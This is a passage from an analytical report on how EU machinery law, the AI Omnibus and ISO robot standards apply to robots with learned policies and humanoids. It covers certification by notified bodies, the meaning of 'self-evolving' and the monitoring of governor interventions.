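Ordinary retraining doesn't meet this definition, because the existing governor is still enough. A manufacturer can also plan for updates, but its original risk assessment must then cover the hazards they could introduce. It can't do this for unspecified future skills, because nobody can assess a hazard before knowing the tool or the task.

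### Where the robot standards stand

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has two parts. Part 1 treats the robot as partly completed machinery, and Part 2 covers the installation that an integrator builds with it. The usual grade for safety functions is PL d or SIL 2. Small, weak robots may use a lower grade, and Part 1 includes a mandatory test of their maximum force.

ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 describe how to achieve and demonstrate such grades. Robot makers commonly apply ISO 13849 to a whole safety function, from sensor to brake, while chip makers apply IEC 61508 to the processors and software inside it. The grades apply to the safety functions, so a robot can meet them whatever policy it runs.

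| Standard | What it covers | Main gap for learned robots | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their installations | Hazards from moving around, places open to the public | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Robots that must balance | In use |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Industrial workplaces | In use |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Places open to the public | Committee draft |
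| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers | Working draft |

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things for people at home or help them walk. It is a better starting point than ISO 10218 for a robot in a restaurant or care home, because ISO 10218 assumes that only working adults come near. A humanoid that works in a warehouse in the morning and greets shoppers in the afternoon needs an assessment for each setting. The ISO project for a common standard may eventually reduce this duplication, but its working draft finished a comment period only in January 2026.

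Standards are voluntary, but a product that follows a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, told ZDNet Korea that companies have to comply once customers or regulators demand certification.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

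The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Parts of its annex on safety requirements read almost like a specification for a non-overridable governor. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. After a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

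The manufacturer also has to protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine has to record any changes to its software. A log of the safety software versions installed after the sale must cover five years. These records support the separation argument because an inspector can use them to check whether an update changed the governor.

Control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying autonomy must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space" and allow it to be corrected at all times. A governor can enforce the movement space, but one that measures only speed and distance can't detect which task the arm is doing. If a learned policy counts as self-evolving, its manufacturer needs some other way to keep it to its task, such as a fixed list of permitted tools and instructions.

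Who has to assess the robot depends on where the learning takes place.

| Product | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Robot with a learned policy and a conventional governor | The manufacturer |
| Conventional person detector or safety controller sold separately | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement, otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving safety function that uses machine learning | A notified body |

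A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. When a robot contains a self-evolving safety function, the notified body assesses only the embedded system that performs it, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The body's certificate lasts at most five years. If developers retrain the safety function's network during that time, it is no longer the version the body examined, so they can't treat the retraining as an ordinary policy update.

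### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the interpretation of that term affects almost every learned person detector. Developers usually train such a network, fix its weights and install it. On a narrow reading, a network that no longer changes is not evolving, so the mandatory outside assessment wouldn't apply.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, favours a broader reading of "self-evolving" based on what the system can do. Under this reading, a system trained before deployment could still count as self-evolving if its design lets it adapt its behaviour based on what it learned. Intertek acknowledges that most machine learning models have fixed parameters once deployed. Its reading would also bring more work to certifiers such as Intertek, which is a reason to wait for an official interpretation.

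That interpretation is late. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the European Commission published a draft chapter on control systems and cybersecurity in October 2026. The group drafting the Commission's guide had not yet fully approved the part on AI safety functions, and the finished guide won't be legally binding.

The broader reading seems better for safety, because freezing a detector's weights doesn't reveal which people it will miss. But a manufacturer can't be sure a court would agree, because "self-evolving" more naturally describes a system that keeps changing.

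### What the AI Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act has its own rules for high-risk AI, including AI that acts as a safety component in a product. A manufacturer of a robot with a learned person detector therefore faced two sets of requirements. The AI Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, removed most of this overlap on 27 July 2026 by moving machinery to a different section of the AI Act's product list. As a result, most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machines.

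The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, also lets manufacturers use harmonised standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should, in principle, need only one conformity assessment where it might have needed two, but cautions that the level of protection depends on what the Commission writes.

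The digital rights network EDRi urged lawmakers to reject the Omnibus deal. One of its concerns, set out in *AI Omnibus deal*, is that the change pushes AI in machinery away from the AI Act's general rules and towards sector rules. That concern is reasonable while the replacement requirements don't exist. The Machinery Regulation will apply without them for about 18 months after January 2027. But the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so keeping machinery under the Act's general rules would not have closed this gap.

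Some official guidance does not yet reflect the change. In their recommendations on this point, which date from 2025, the notified bodies still tell assessors to check learned safety components against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### Is approval easier if learning stays outside the safety function?

A manufacturer that pairs a learned policy with a conventional governor can normally carry out the robot's conformity assessment itself and retrain the policy without returning to a notified body. It also has a good argument that the policy falls outside the AI Act's high-risk class because, according to the Omnibus, that class covers safety components only in products that need third-party assessment.

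Without a governor, a robot's policy could count as a safety component under the AI Act, because the definition includes any component whose failure endangers people. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give a method for classifying systems because an exhaustive list of high-risk systems isn't feasible. Each manufacturer therefore has to apply that method to its own robot.

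This advantage may also discourage manufacturers from adding protection. Suppose a manufacturer adds a camera network that slows the arm when it detects a child but can never raise a limit, so it can only reduce risk. The network still seems to meet the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety function, which is one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. On the broader reading of "self-evolving", the manufacturer would then have to pay for an outside assessment that it could avoid by leaving the network out or describing it as a comfort feature. ISO/IEC TR 5469 treats AI that only adds protection more leniently, and the Commission's guide could usefully do the same.

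The separation also leaves hazards outside the governor with little independent scrutiny. A notified body that examines only a learned safety system need not examine tasks such as handing out medicine or carrying hot drinks. The manufacturer still has to cover these tasks in its risk assessment, but it assesses its own work. The Commission can respond by adding a category of machinery to the list that requires a notified body. If the category poses a serious potential risk, the grounds for adding it include missing harmonised standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment, both of which currently apply to humanoids.

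### The missing standard for robots that balance

None of ISO 10218, ISO 3691-4 and ISO 13482 fully covers two-legged robots in industry. In 2025, MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, published a case for a new standard.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, the stage when committee members comment on the text. It covers industrial robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, and a later Part 2 will cover their installation. The draft excludes places open to the public, as well as robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator. It would therefore not have applied to the humanoid that kicked a boy at the park in Urumqi.

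More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the text, according to ZDNet Korea. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, three years after the project's approval, and calls this fast for a standard. Manufacturers plan to act sooner. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to leave their cages by April 2028. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available by the end of 2027.

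In the EU, a manufacturer can sell a robot that no standard covers if it shows directly that the robot meets the Regulation's requirements. Some of these are hard for a two-legged robot to meet, such as the requirement that a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet fully, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. This probably allows a robot that sits down when people come near, but a robot that may topple onto them would be much harder to defend.

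For now, most of the available solutions are partial:

- Agility keeps its current robots behind barriers, so that a fall can't reach anyone.
- Manufacturers certify individual parts, such as a safety controller or a motor drive, under the existing standards.
- Engineers borrow rules written for other machines, as the Siemens researchers did when they placed a light curtain in front of a walking robot.
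- Companies show unfinished products at trade fairs. EU law allows this if a sign states that the robot doesn't comply and the exhibitor takes adequate measures to protect people during demonstrations.

Barriers are the most convincing of these because they don't depend on the balance controller, but they prevent the close cooperation that manufacturers advertise.

### A certified part in an uncertified workplace

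Critics of component certificates point out that a robot with a flawless governor can still be dangerous in its workplace. The governor's certifier can confirm the governor's failure rate and its separation from the policy, but not whether the fence around the robot has a gap or the arm will hold a blade.

The established approach makes the integrator responsible for the finished installation, as Part 2 of ISO 10218 does. This works for an arm bolted to a bench, but it is harder to apply to a humanoid that a customer unpacks, gives a new skill and sends to another department, because there may be no integrator. The Machinery Regulation closes part of this gap by treating a machine as complete when it lacks only the software for its intended application. A company that sells a finished humanoid without a policy therefore can't avoid the manufacturer's duties by calling it a component.

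The manufacturer then has to state which tools, loads, floors and tasks its assessment covers. It should enforce as many of these conditions as it can. For example, the safety controller could check the gripper's electronic ID and keep the arm at low speed if it didn't recognise the tool. For conditions that no sensor can check, such as whether children visit the site, the customer's site needs a short assessment before the robot starts work there.

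### Who checks the checkers

Commercial interests extend beyond NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for its own platform. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says the component supplier helps draft the standard for balancing robots, and lists early knowledge of market expectations as a benefit of taking part.

Leaving the final certification decision to someone who doesn't profit from selling the platform is a better safeguard than excluding suppliers, who employ many of the people who understand how the machines fail. An accredited third-party certifier must show an accreditation body that it is competent and impartial, and can lose its accreditation if it isn't. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the manufacturer still pays the certifier.

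Certificates would deserve more trust if they listed the edition of each standard, the safety functions tested, the permitted tools and loads, and the version of the safety program. Buyers could then see whether a certificate covers their use.

### Learning from robots in use

There is little evidence from robots in use, and the official statistics aren't designed to reveal problems with new kinds of robot. Minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a study of accidents with high-risk machinery. National data were inconsistent and lacked detail. The study focuses on workplaces because the European database that also covers other injuries had an incompatible structure. The study would therefore probably not include a case in which a robot injured a child at a show.

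The Machinery Regulation will improve records for robots with self-evolving control systems, because data on their safety software's decisions must be available for a year. But these records exist only to demonstrate conformity when an authority asks for them, so they won't automatically help other manufacturers. The requirements due by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. They will apply only to high-risk AI, so a learned policy behind a conventional governor may not be covered.

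Manufacturers can voluntarily monitor such robots by having the governor record each intervention. Interventions are a useful measure because they happen far more often than accidents. Suppose the governor intervenes once per 100 hours on average under the old policy, and the developer installs a new policy on ten robots. In a week of continuous operation, the old policy would have caused about 17 interventions on those robots. If the new one causes 34, the increase is probably not due to chance, and the developer can withdraw the policy before it reaches the rest of the fleet.

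The count doesn't include hazards the governor can't detect, such as a spilled hot drink, so staff also need an easy way to report near misses. Erikk Cass of iMerit, a training-data supplier, argues in Koetsier's article that a manufacturer earns trust by showing how it learns from unexpected situations and failures. His company would profit from that work, but the point is sound. Each lesson may lead the manufacturer to retrain the policy, and it can release the new version quickly only if the safety case doesn't depend on the old version.
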